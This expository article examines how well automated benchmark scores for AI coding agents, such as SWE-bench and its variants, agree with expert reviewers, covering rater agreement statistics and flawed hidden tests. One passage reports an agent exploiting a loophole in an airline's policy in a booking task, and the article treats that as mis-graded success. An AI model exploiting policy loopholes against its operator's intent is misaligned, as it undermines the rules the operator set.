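# Automated benchmark scores as stand-ins for expert judgement of software and agent work

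## What is compared: automated scores and expert judgement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for giving a system's work on them a numerical score. For software written by AI, a program usually computes the score without anyone reading the code. AI companies use these scores to promote new models, and their customers use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra (2026) describes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

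The older way to judge software is to have someone qualified read it. In an open-source project, that person is a maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building evaluations, treats human review as the quality standard, but such review is slow and expensive. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, has 2,294 tasks, so a maintainer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 380 hours to review one model once.

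A program scores submissions in place of the maintainer. An automated grader is any program that turns a submission into a score without a human reading it. An expert label is a qualified human's verdict on one submission, and it is the standard for checking the grader. How often the two disagree, and whether it matters, depends on what the grader measures and what people want to conclude from the score.

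### One task, from issue to percentage

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, and selected merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, which the model never sees. The remaining changes became the reference patch, the set of code changes a human wrote to resolve the issue. The researchers kept a task only if at least one test failed without the reference patch and passed with it.

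One of the surviving tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that HuberRegressor, one of its regression routines, crashed on true/false input values. The user expected the library to convert them to decimal numbers, as its LinearRegression routine already did. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, the issue text and the code that the reference patch edits. Current agents get the whole repository and find the right file themselves. Claude 2 wrote a patch that adds a small function, `_validate_data`, to do the conversion, and calls it before fitting starts.

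Grading then went as follows:

1. The grading program restores the project to its state just before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests, then applies the model's patch.
3. It runs the tests and records a pass or a fail for each.
4. It marks the task "resolved" if every test that the reference patch had repaired now passes, and every test that already worked still does. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero.

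The HuberRegressor task had one test of the first sort and nine of the second. Claude 2's patch passed all ten, so the task counted as resolved. Under the same conditions, the model resolved 110 of the 2,294 tasks, a score of 4.8%. There is no partial credit, so a patch that passed nine of the ten tests would have scored zero.

Anthropic reports that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for fairness, rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Each task is still scored by running tests on the modified code, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents the research group's own runs.

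### The same patch in front of a maintainer

A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it into the project as it stands. Passing ten tests is part of that, and an important part in the HuberRegressor case, because the patch fixes the crash.

The nine older tests provide some evidence against side effects, but only in the code they exercise. A maintainer would also read the surrounding code and ask what else depends on it.

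Test results also don't reflect some of what scikit-learn asks of contributors. Its *Developers' Tips and Tricks* asks for a new test that fails without the change and passes with it, and for a changelog entry. Claude 2's patch edits a single source file and contains neither. The project's contribution rules also tell people to follow its coding guidelines, leave unrelated lines alone so that a pull request keeps to its stated scope, and write comments that explain why the code does something. It's a little unfair to hold all this against the model, since it was asked only for a fix, but a patch with an excellent test and a clear changelog entry would have received the same score.

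Claude 2's patch is weakest in its design. *What to look for in a code review*, a guide from Google, puts the overall design of a change first, ahead of whether the change does what its developer intended. HuberRegressor already called a checking function, `check_X_y`, which can convert data types if it is passed the right argument. The human fix used that argument, while Claude 2 wrote a second mechanism with a parameter that its code never uses. Jimenez and colleagues themselves note that the patch could be more efficient and may introduce inconsistencies in style and organisation.

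We don't know whether scikit-learn's maintainers would have merged the change, because none of them ruled on it. A merge generally requires two core developers to agree, and some reviewers would have accepted the helper function or asked for a quick revision.

### Four kinds of automated grader

Tests are only one way to grade by machine. The graders in current use fall into four kinds:

- Hidden tests run on the agent's code after submission and decide pass or fail.
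- Final-state checks inspect the environment after the agent stops and compare it with the expected result, for example by looking in an airline's database for the reservation that the agent reported making.
- Code metrics compute a number from the source code itself, such as cyclomatic complexity, the count of independent paths through a function.
- Model judges are language models that score a submission or choose between two, often with a rubric, a list of written and sometimes weighted criteria.

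Many evaluations mix scoring methods. FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks written by open-source maintainers, combines automated tests with a model judge. Failing any blocking criterion sets the weighted score to zero.

Different kinds of automated score can give conflicting results for the same patch. In another SWE-bench task, from the Requests library, Claude 2's correct fix took 6 lines and the human fix took 11. But the shorter patch raised the complexity of an already busy class from 3 to 5, while the human fix put most of its new logic in a simpler function. Claude 2's patch passes the tests, but a maintainer who saw the complexity score might question it.

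### Wrong by which standard

A submission with both a grader's verdict and an expert label falls into one of four categories. The table lists them with invented counts for 100 patches.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 82 (agreement) | 8 (false positive) | 90 |
| Grader fails | 8 (false negative) | 2 (agreement) | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A false positive is work that passes the grader but fails the expert standard, and a false negative is the reverse.

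Authors mean different things by the expert standard. Some mean functional correctness, so a false positive is a patch that passes the tests but doesn't work. Others mean mergeability, so a false positive is a patch that passes but that a maintainer would reject, perhaps only for its style. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites both kinds of finding. In one study, 7.8% of passing patches failed tests written by the projects' own developers. In the other, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers rejected roughly half of the passing patches. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Claude 2's HuberRegressor patch, for example, is a correct pass by the first standard and quite possibly a false positive by the second.

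False negatives have the same ambiguity. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Anthropic considers this a good solution that was wrongly graded as a failure, but an expert employed by the airline might well agree with the grade.

Counting agreements is the obvious way to summarise such a table, and it can mislead badly. The two verdicts above coincide on 84 of 100 patches, which sounds respectable. But imagine two raters who each pass 90% of patches at random, without opening a file. Both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the patches and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck alone. Cohen's kappa removes that luck:

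kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.11, the grader's verdict on a particular patch is very weak evidence of the expert's opinion of it. The grader rejected two of the ten patches the expert rejected, while a random grader with the same pass rate would have rejected one on average.

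Kappa also depends on how common passes are. If grader and expert each passed 50 patches out of 100 and again agreed on 84, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.68. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rates. It also treats the two raters alike, so readers need the table to see whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

### What the number is supposed to measure

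Even if a grader matched an expert on every patch, the tasks might be too narrow for the score to support what people conclude from it. Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence or personality. They call each of these qualities a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as something that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Coding ability is a construct too. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure.

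Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into four linked parts: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For SWE-bench, the phenomenon is skill at real software engineering, the task is to resolve an issue in an existing Python project, and the metric is the share of issues for which all the tests pass. The claim is whatever a reader concludes from that percentage. The HuberRegressor example shows a weakness in the metric, since the ten test results don't show whether code is duplicated. The task is also limited, because fixing a well-described issue is a small part of what engineers do, and a pass rate on such fixes is weak evidence of skill at designing a system or reviewing a colleague's work.

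Standard validity checks include whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct (content validity), whether several measures of the same thing rise and fall together (convergent validity), and whether measures of different things diverge (discriminant validity). Comparing an automated score with expert labels is a check of convergent validity.

Such checks are less common than one might hope. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues went through 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' own judgements were far from unanimous. On the 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a relative of Cohen's that fixes chance agreement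 by the number of answer options alone. (It is a more forgiving measure where one answer dominates: for the 100 patches above it gives 0.68, against Cohen's 0.11.)

That review barely covers the newest coding benchmarks, since only 5.7% of its sample concerned code generation and it left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap by examining the nine coding benchmarks in the release reports of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest frontier models at the time. Of the eight benchmarks with enough documentation to analyse, seven report a pass rate. Only two came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and one of the researchers inferred it for the other six from the kind of tasks included.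 This is evidence about what benchmark developers write down. Berndt and colleagues did not audit the grading, and they note that their findings don't make any benchmark invalid.

In a position paper, Gorinova and colleagues go further and argue that hidden tests check only local behaviour, so an agent can pass every test while degrading the codebase in ways a reviewer would immediately reject. They all work for Tessl, a software vendor with its own agent system to promote, but the HuberRegressor patch is a mild example of the problem they describe.

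### Level, ranking and trend

The last link in the chain, the claim, comes in three versions that people tend to run together.

Some readers take a score as a level, meaning the share of work that would be acceptable. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The size of the grader's errors matters directly for this use, because false positives push the score above the true level and false negatives pull it below. These errors can also cancel out, so even a correct level doesn't show which patches are safe to merge. In the table above, the grader's and the expert's results are both 90%, but they disagree about 16 patches.

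Others only want a ranking of models, which can be correct even if the grader is far too lenient. Suppose two models score 60% and 50%, and maintainers would accept 30% and 20% of their work. Both scores are far too high, but the order is right. The order can be wrong when the grader's errors favour one model, for instance if the first model writes code that passes tests but is so untidy that maintainers would accept only 15% of it. A ranking of agents also reflects their harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop around each model. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Gorinova and colleagues found entries for Claude Opus 4.6 between 58.0% and 79.8% depending on the harness.

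The third claim, about the trend, holds only if the grader's error stays about the same size over time. SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in model releases, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the company tracks and forecasts coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If a benchmark overstated acceptable work by 10 percentage points last year and by 20 this year, a 30-point rise in the score would correspond to a 20-point rise in work that an expert would accept. METR reports level and trend separately for this reason and is much more confident in its result on level. It does not object to using benchmarks to compare models.

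The three claims require different evidence. Expert labels on a representative sample of one agent's work are enough to check a level. Checking a ranking requires labels on the work of several agents, ideally on the same tasks and from reviewers who don't know which agent did which work. Checking a trend requires labels on work from successive generations of models, from experts whose standards have not changed.

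## How far experts agree with one another

Expert labels are a reliable standard only to the extent that the experts agree. If two maintainers would give opposite verdicts on the HuberRegressor patch, a grader that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Several research teams have measured agreement by having people judge the same work independently, and it is often lower than one would expect of experts.

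### Three engineers and 52 patches

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied program repair at Google. They started with 52 machine-written patches for five bugs reported by the company's sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors such as reading a variable before it has a value. All 52 patches made the failing test pass. For each bug, three of the authors each read the bug report and the human fix, wrote their own rubric, and then judged whether each patch was a valid fix.

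Agreement among the three raters was poor. Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for three or more raters, was 0.31, and values for the three pairs of raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.39. The raters disagreed about the root cause, how much unnecessary change to tolerate, and non-functional requirements, and they sometimes misunderstood the code.

Each rater also judged the patches with a colleague's rubric. A rater's verdicts under the two rubrics agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, while the verdicts of two raters using the same rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84. The choice of rubric therefore had a large effect on the verdicts.

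The three raters then reviewed their disagreements and designed a rubric template with sections for the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Three new raters applied rubrics that followed this template to the same 52 patches and reached a kappa of 0.66.

That is a big improvement, but it comes from only five bugs, and the template grew out of arguments about these same patches. A rubric can also produce agreement by fixing the answer to a question on which good engineers differ. One example in the paper, for an uninitialized variable, requires a particular C++ feature and names the file where the fix belongs, so a patch that solves the problem another way counts as invalid.

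Shared rubrics did not remove disagreement either. In a larger test, three authors applied them to 115 patches for 48 bugs and were unanimous on 81, or about 70%. Any two raters agreed on about 80% of the patches.

### What changes an expert's verdict

Ratings depend partly on who gives them. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 professional Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each task. They rated how clear the issue was and whether the hidden tests would accept reasonable solutions. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated the developers' agreement from the published ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Krippendorff recommends relying on labels only if alpha reaches about 0.67. It was 0.24 for issue clarity (the paper also reports 0.21) and 0.41 for the tests.

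These ratings are of tasks, and people may well agree more about patches. Alpha, like kappa, can also be low when one answer dominates. Still, the ratings determined which tasks entered the benchmark.

Oliva and colleagues then tried to reach better agreement themselves. Seven software-engineering researchers, all with at least three years of professional development experience, rated 840 tasks from a similar collection, SWE-Gym. They spent a week on calibration, met at least weekly to discuss conflicts, and put in about 882 hours. Their alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests. Agreement on the tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the week they reached SQLGlot, which they knew much less well. This only suggests that familiarity helped, since the tasks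 changed along with the project, but the researchers concluded that such labelling needs developers who actively contribute to each project.

Maintainers are the natural judges of whether a patch should be merged, because they know the project's unwritten conventions. Outside engineers, such as those OpenAI used to audit SWE-bench Verified, can check a patch against stated requirements but have to guess at those conventions. Researchers who rate their own system's output know the rubric well but have a stake in the result.

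Reviewers may also judge work differently when they know its source. They might, for example, read a patch more suspiciously or more indulgently if they know a model wrote it. Two studies hid the models' names from their raters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) examines how AI agents plan chemistry experiments, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agents explain the inner workings of neural networks. Hiding the names is a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but neither study had a comparison group of raters who knew them, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

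Agreement also depends on what reviewers can see and run. OpenAI's raters judged an issue's clarity without seeing the discussion below it, so a maintainer who remembered that discussion might have found the same issue clear. Running the code helps a reviewer who suspects that a patch doesn't work, but it would have settled few of the disagreements at Google, where only 2 of the 34 disputed patches in the larger test were disputed over functional correctness. All 34 had already passed the test that had failed before the change, which had presumably filtered out the obvious failures.

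Finally, judging a patch in a study differs from deciding whether to merge it. A maintainer can ask for changes and has to live with whatever they merge, while a study participant usually gives one verdict and bears no consequences. The resulting difference in verdicts may be large, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human reference patches, all of which the projects had merged.

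### Experts as the comparison point for a grader

Agreement between experts is the fair comparison for an automated grader, and OpenAI uses it for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. If two experts agree with each other at a kappa of 0.6, a model judge that agrees with one of them at 0.6 differs from that expert about as much as a colleague would, even though 0.6 looks mediocre on its own. Reaching 0.9 would require the judge to predict one person's quirks. The experts and the grader have to judge the same items on the same scale, because agreement depends on how hard the items are and how common passes are.

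Kuroki and colleagues made this comparison with agents that had five rounds of simulated experiments to work out which of 20 candidate mechanisms explained a chemical reaction. Two researchers with chemistry expertise read 60 samples of the agents' written reasoning and scored each 0, 1 or 2. Two language models scored the same samples, and the team averaged the models' scores. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the samples in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

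One criterion was whether the agent had predicted how the proposed experiment would turn out under each candidate mechanism. The two experts' scores on it correlated at 0.651 with each other, and at 0.590 and 0.723 with the model judge's scores, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

It did less well on whether the proposed experiment would actually test the difference between the candidates. Here the experts correlated with each other at 0.727, but with the judge at only 0.407 and 0.535. Without the experts' figure, one could easily have blamed the judge's low correlations on a subjective question. The confidence intervals overlap, though, so 60 samples don't establish the gap firmly. The judge's top marks were reliable even here: on the 21 samples to which both models gave a 2, each expert's average was 1.95. (Correlations alone would miss a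 judge that was consistently too generous, since adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged.)

Khan and colleagues' agent studies circuits, groups of components inside a neural network that together perform a task. It forms a hypothesis about what each component does, plans an experiment to test it, and writes an explanation. Two computer-science graduate students with machine-learning experience and two model judges rated the results. To compare people with models, the researchers used the lower score from each pair.

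| What the raters judged | Measure | Human and human | Human and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuroki and colleagues: predictions under each mechanism | Spearman | 0.651 | 0.590, 0.723 |
| Kuroki and colleagues: design of the experiment | Spearman | 0.727 | 0.407, 0.535 |
| Khan and colleagues: description of a component's role | Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Khan and colleagues: description of the circuit's task | Cohen's kappa | 0.96 | 0.86 |
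| Khan and colleagues: soundness of the test plan | Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The model judges agreed with the humans about the soundness of test plans as well as the humans agreed with each other. Khan and colleagues still decided not to make test-plan soundness an official metric of their benchmark. They were right, because matching the experts means little when the experts can't agree on what they are looking for. In a smaller sample that covered all four of their agents, the two students' agreement on test plans was only 0.37, and agreement between a student and a model ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 across the four pairings.

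The students had a reference answer for the role and task descriptions, but only general definitions and examples for the test plan. That probably explains much of the difference, and it is consistent with the effect of a shared rubric on the engineers at Google.

### Why expert agreement is not a ceiling

A grader can agree more closely with the average of two experts than the experts agree with each other. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (Selak, Krechel and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 30 answers that an AI agent had given to questions about factory simulations. Their ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.807, and the researchers began by assuming that no grader could do better than the agreement between experts. But the ratings from GPT-4.1, one of four models they tried as judges, had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' average.

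The researchers attribute this to averaging, and a simple model shows how it works. Suppose each expert's rating is a true value that both experts are trying to estimate, plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. The correlation *r* between two experts is then the share of the variation in one expert's ratings that comes from the true value. Errors partly cancel in an average, so for the average of *k* experts that share rises to

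reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With two experts and *r* = 0.807, the result is 1.614 / 1.807 ≈ 0.89. The correlation between two sets of ratings is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which gives three useful figures:

- A perfect grader, which always gave the true value, would correlate with one expert at √0.807 ≈ 0.90.
- The same perfect grader would correlate with the average of both experts at √0.893 ≈ 0.95.
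- A third expert, no better than the first two, would correlate with their average at √(0.807 × 0.893) ≈ 0.85.

GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.90 with the experts' average should be compared with about 0.85, the correlation expected of a third expert, rather than with 0.81. GPT-4.1 is still higher, but not convincingly, because 30 answers give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.95 and it was the best of the four candidates. The other three had correlations between 0.70 and 0.80, below that expected of a third expert.

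The comparison can also be unfair to the automated grader if the human raters helped to decide the labels against which both are scored. This happened in the 115-patch test by Shi and colleagues, where the raters agreed with the panel's final labels at an average kappa of 0.76 and the model judge reached 0.57. It would be fairer to leave one rater out, form the label from the others, and compare both the omitted rater and the judge with it.

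### Noise and differences in standards

The calculation above assumes that experts are all estimating the same thing and differ only by random error. Some disagreement is random noise, as when a tired or hurried reviewer overlooks a requirement they would have caught on another day. Other disagreement is stable. For example, one maintainer refuses any patch with unrelated edits, another doesn't mind them, and both would say the same next month.

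Kappa falls both when reviewers hold different standards and when individual reviewers are inconsistent, and its value doesn't show which happened. The direct test is to give reviewers the same patch again some weeks later, with the same criteria, and count how often they change their minds. The self-agreement figures from Google can't answer this question because the raters changed rubrics.

The disputes over 34 patches at Google can be roughly divided into noise and differences in standards. In 15 cases, a rater had overlooked or failed to apply something in the rubric, which is mostly noise. Another 9 concerned unnecessary changes, and 8 came from rubrics that were unclear or open to different readings. Those 17 look more like differences in standards, which persisted even though everyone had the same rubric. The last 2 were the disputes about whether the code worked.

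A majority vote reduces random error. If three reviewers share a standard and each makes a random mistake on 10% of patches, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same patch, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose reviewers make no slips, but 60% of a project's maintainers would accept a certain patch with stray edits and 40% would refuse it. A random panel of three would accept it by majority vote about 65% of the time, so the label depends on who is on the panel. A very large panel would accept it almost every time, but that consistency would hide the 40% who would refuse it. If a grader rejected the patch, its verdict would be counted as a false negative even though it matched theirs.

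Disagreement among raters can also make an accuracy figure less solid than it looks. Oliva and colleagues built an automated labeller for SWE-bench tasks and compared it with the majority vote of OpenAI's raters. On issue clarity, it matched the vote on 87.3% of 110 tasks. But these votes came from the screening in which alpha was 0.24, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of them were two to one.

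Other ways of combining verdicts also involve a choice of standard. Taking the lower of two scores, as Khan and colleagues did, adopts the stricter rater's view. Discussion, which Shi and colleagues used, is good at correcting slips because one rater can point out a requirement that another missed. But when raters' standards differ, discussion produces a compromise that another panel might not have reached.

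Keeping the individual votes is therefore useful. They show, for instance, that the Google judge's false positives were concentrated on controversial patches. Of the 46 patches that the raters unanimously rejected, the judge passed 8, or 17%. Of the 25 that they rejected only after discussion, it passed 14, or 56%. A different panel might have agreed with the judge on some of those 14.

Many datasets don't have votes from several judges on each item, which limits how well they can measure agreement. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) discusses a benchmark of code clones (similar or equivalent pieces of code). Several judges labelled 9,533 of its methods, and at least one judge dissented on 14.5% of these. But 88% of all the methods in the benchmark had only one judge, so we can't tell which of those labels a second judge would have disputed. According to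 the paper, a dissenting vote doesn't make the final label wrong, and agreement is necessary for valid labels but doesn't prove that they are valid. For example, if a rubric wrongly requires one language feature, three reviewers who follow it will agree to reject a good patch that lacks the feature.

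## Hidden tests: how they grade and where they go wrong

Hidden tests are far more consistent than human reviewers. Running the same tests twice on the same patch almost always produces the same result. But a test suite can consistently apply the wrong standard, like a rubric that requires one particular language feature. Whether the standard is right depends on where the tests came from and why their author wrote them.

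### How the tests reach a verdict

SWE-bench runs each test twice, once without the reference patch and once with it, to determine which tests to use for grading. A test can pass or fail in each run, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Without the reference patch | With the reference patch | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Must pass, as evidence that the patch fixes the issue |
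| Passes | Passes | Must still pass, as evidence that nothing else broke |
| Fails | Fails | None |
| Passes | Fails | None |

This sorting doesn't use the issue text. If the human developer did more than the issue required, tests of the extra work go in the first row, and every submission has to pass them.

A patch that fails one test fails the whole task, so small amounts of strictness add up. Suppose a task has 20 tests, and each has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct patch over an irrelevant detail. If those chances are independent, a correct patch fails the task with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

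Adding a test can only turn a pass into a fail, so extra tests can remove false positives but not false negatives. A badly chosen test creates new false negatives.

The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, not all of the project's tests (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). A patch can still pass if it breaks something that another file tests.

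Some errors come not from the tests but from the program that extracts their results from the text that testing tools print. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's parsers often misread this text. Django, a web framework, prints some test names on one line and a description with the result on the next. In one task the parser took the description, "Regression for #9362", for the name of the test. When Yu and colleagues repaired the parsers, the test lists changed for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches that had counted as passes turned out to be failures.

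Hidden tests can also fail correct work. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe an agent that correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, another web framework, and then updated the project's tests, as instructed. The hidden tests were a set of edits to the same file, and they could no longer be applied after the agent's changes, so the grader recorded a failure. Such collisions affected as many as 32% of the bugs in one complete run. The researchers' grader now restores the test files before it adds the hidden tests. The computing environment can also cause failures. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines.

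### Why one developer's tests fit other solutions badly

A developer who adds tests to a pull request wants to show that the change works and to stop later edits from breaking it. The tests don't need to catch every incorrect alternative, because a reviewer will also read the code. The developer also has no reason to make sure the tests accept all other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, gives much the same explanation for overly strict tests.

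One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, the notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A patch that reads type hints correctly but calls its helper something else fails at the import, before any test of its behaviour runs.

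Sometimes the mismatch between the prompt and the hidden test is tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, in which the prompt asked for one space and the hidden test required two. A model that followed the instructions failed the whole task, because there was no partial credit.

Tests can also cover work that the task description leaves out. A pull request to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fix the issue described and then fail the tests for the other two.

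Other tests check too little. To resolve one issue in seaborn, a plotting library, the curve-fitting function `PolyFit` had to handle missing data in its inputs *x* and *y*. The developer's test used data in which both inputs had missing values. IBM's agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two end up with different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails in the ordinary case where only *x* has a missing value.

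A test suite can be too strict and too loose at the same time, because requiring exact names or spacing doesn't make it check more inputs. A benchmark that rejects a lot of good work may therefore still accept bad work.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has twice measured how common such flaws are, and the results are easy to misquote because of how it chose the tasks.

For the first audit, in February 2026, OpenAI took the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details, like the name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

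The 59% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were chosen because they were the most likely to be flawed. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly notes that a sample selected because of failures can show how grading goes wrong, but an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

The tests for the other 362 tasks may well be too loose. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests can be passed, but an audit of failures can't find incorrect patches that passed.

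If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, close to that limit. A model could still exceed the limit if its training data included the human fix for a flawed task, because it might then use the unstated name that the tests require.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark instead, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

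- AI agents with access to each project's code examined every task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this figure is a share of the whole benchmark. It is probably too low, since neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

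The audit sorts the flaws into four types. (The first two are the "narrow" and "wide" tests of the February audit under new names.)

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests enforce a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Reasonable work fails |
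| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Work that follows the prompt fails |

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. OpenAI says the agent review was conservative, because the engineers more often saw several flaws in one task. Tests that are too loose may also simply be harder to spot. A reviewer can spot an overly strict test by looking at a good patch that failed it, but to see that a test is too loose, they have to think of a bad patch that would pass. The first filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, so tasks that were too easy to pass may not have reached either review. I would therefore treat even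 9.4% as a low estimate.

Models can still pass "broken" tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers', so the model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests can explain only some of these passes, since they were the main problem in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The rest presumably came from lucky guesses, remembered solutions, or tasks that the reviewers judged too harshly.

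OpenAI has a stake in the audit's outcome. The Decoder reports that its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But others have found similar flaws. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified collected 119 tasks, out of the benchmark's 731, that people had publicly reported as faulty, and revised 102 of them. In 75 cases the tests were too narrow, requiring an exact string, type or ordering that the task never specified.

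After the second audit OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and didn't name a replacement.

### Wrong patches that pass

The easiest way to find false positives is to run passing patches against the tests that the grader leaves out. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and ran every available test file in each project. They excluded tests of coding conventions and tests that gave inconsistent results. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passed. On average, the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points.

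One of the 68 was a patch that changed how Django encodes session data. An existing test for the matching decoding function failed, which suggests that Django could no longer decode session data it had encoded. The developer's test for this was already in the project, in a file the grader doesn't run.

But a patch can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, a program that looks for differences in behaviour between two patches. It finds functions that the patches affect and that developers' tests call directly. It then prompts a language model with both patches and the surrounding code to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude chance results.

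It found differences from the human fix in 29.6% of the passing patches. In one SymPy task, creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but also the correct error for points that do have imaginary coordinates.

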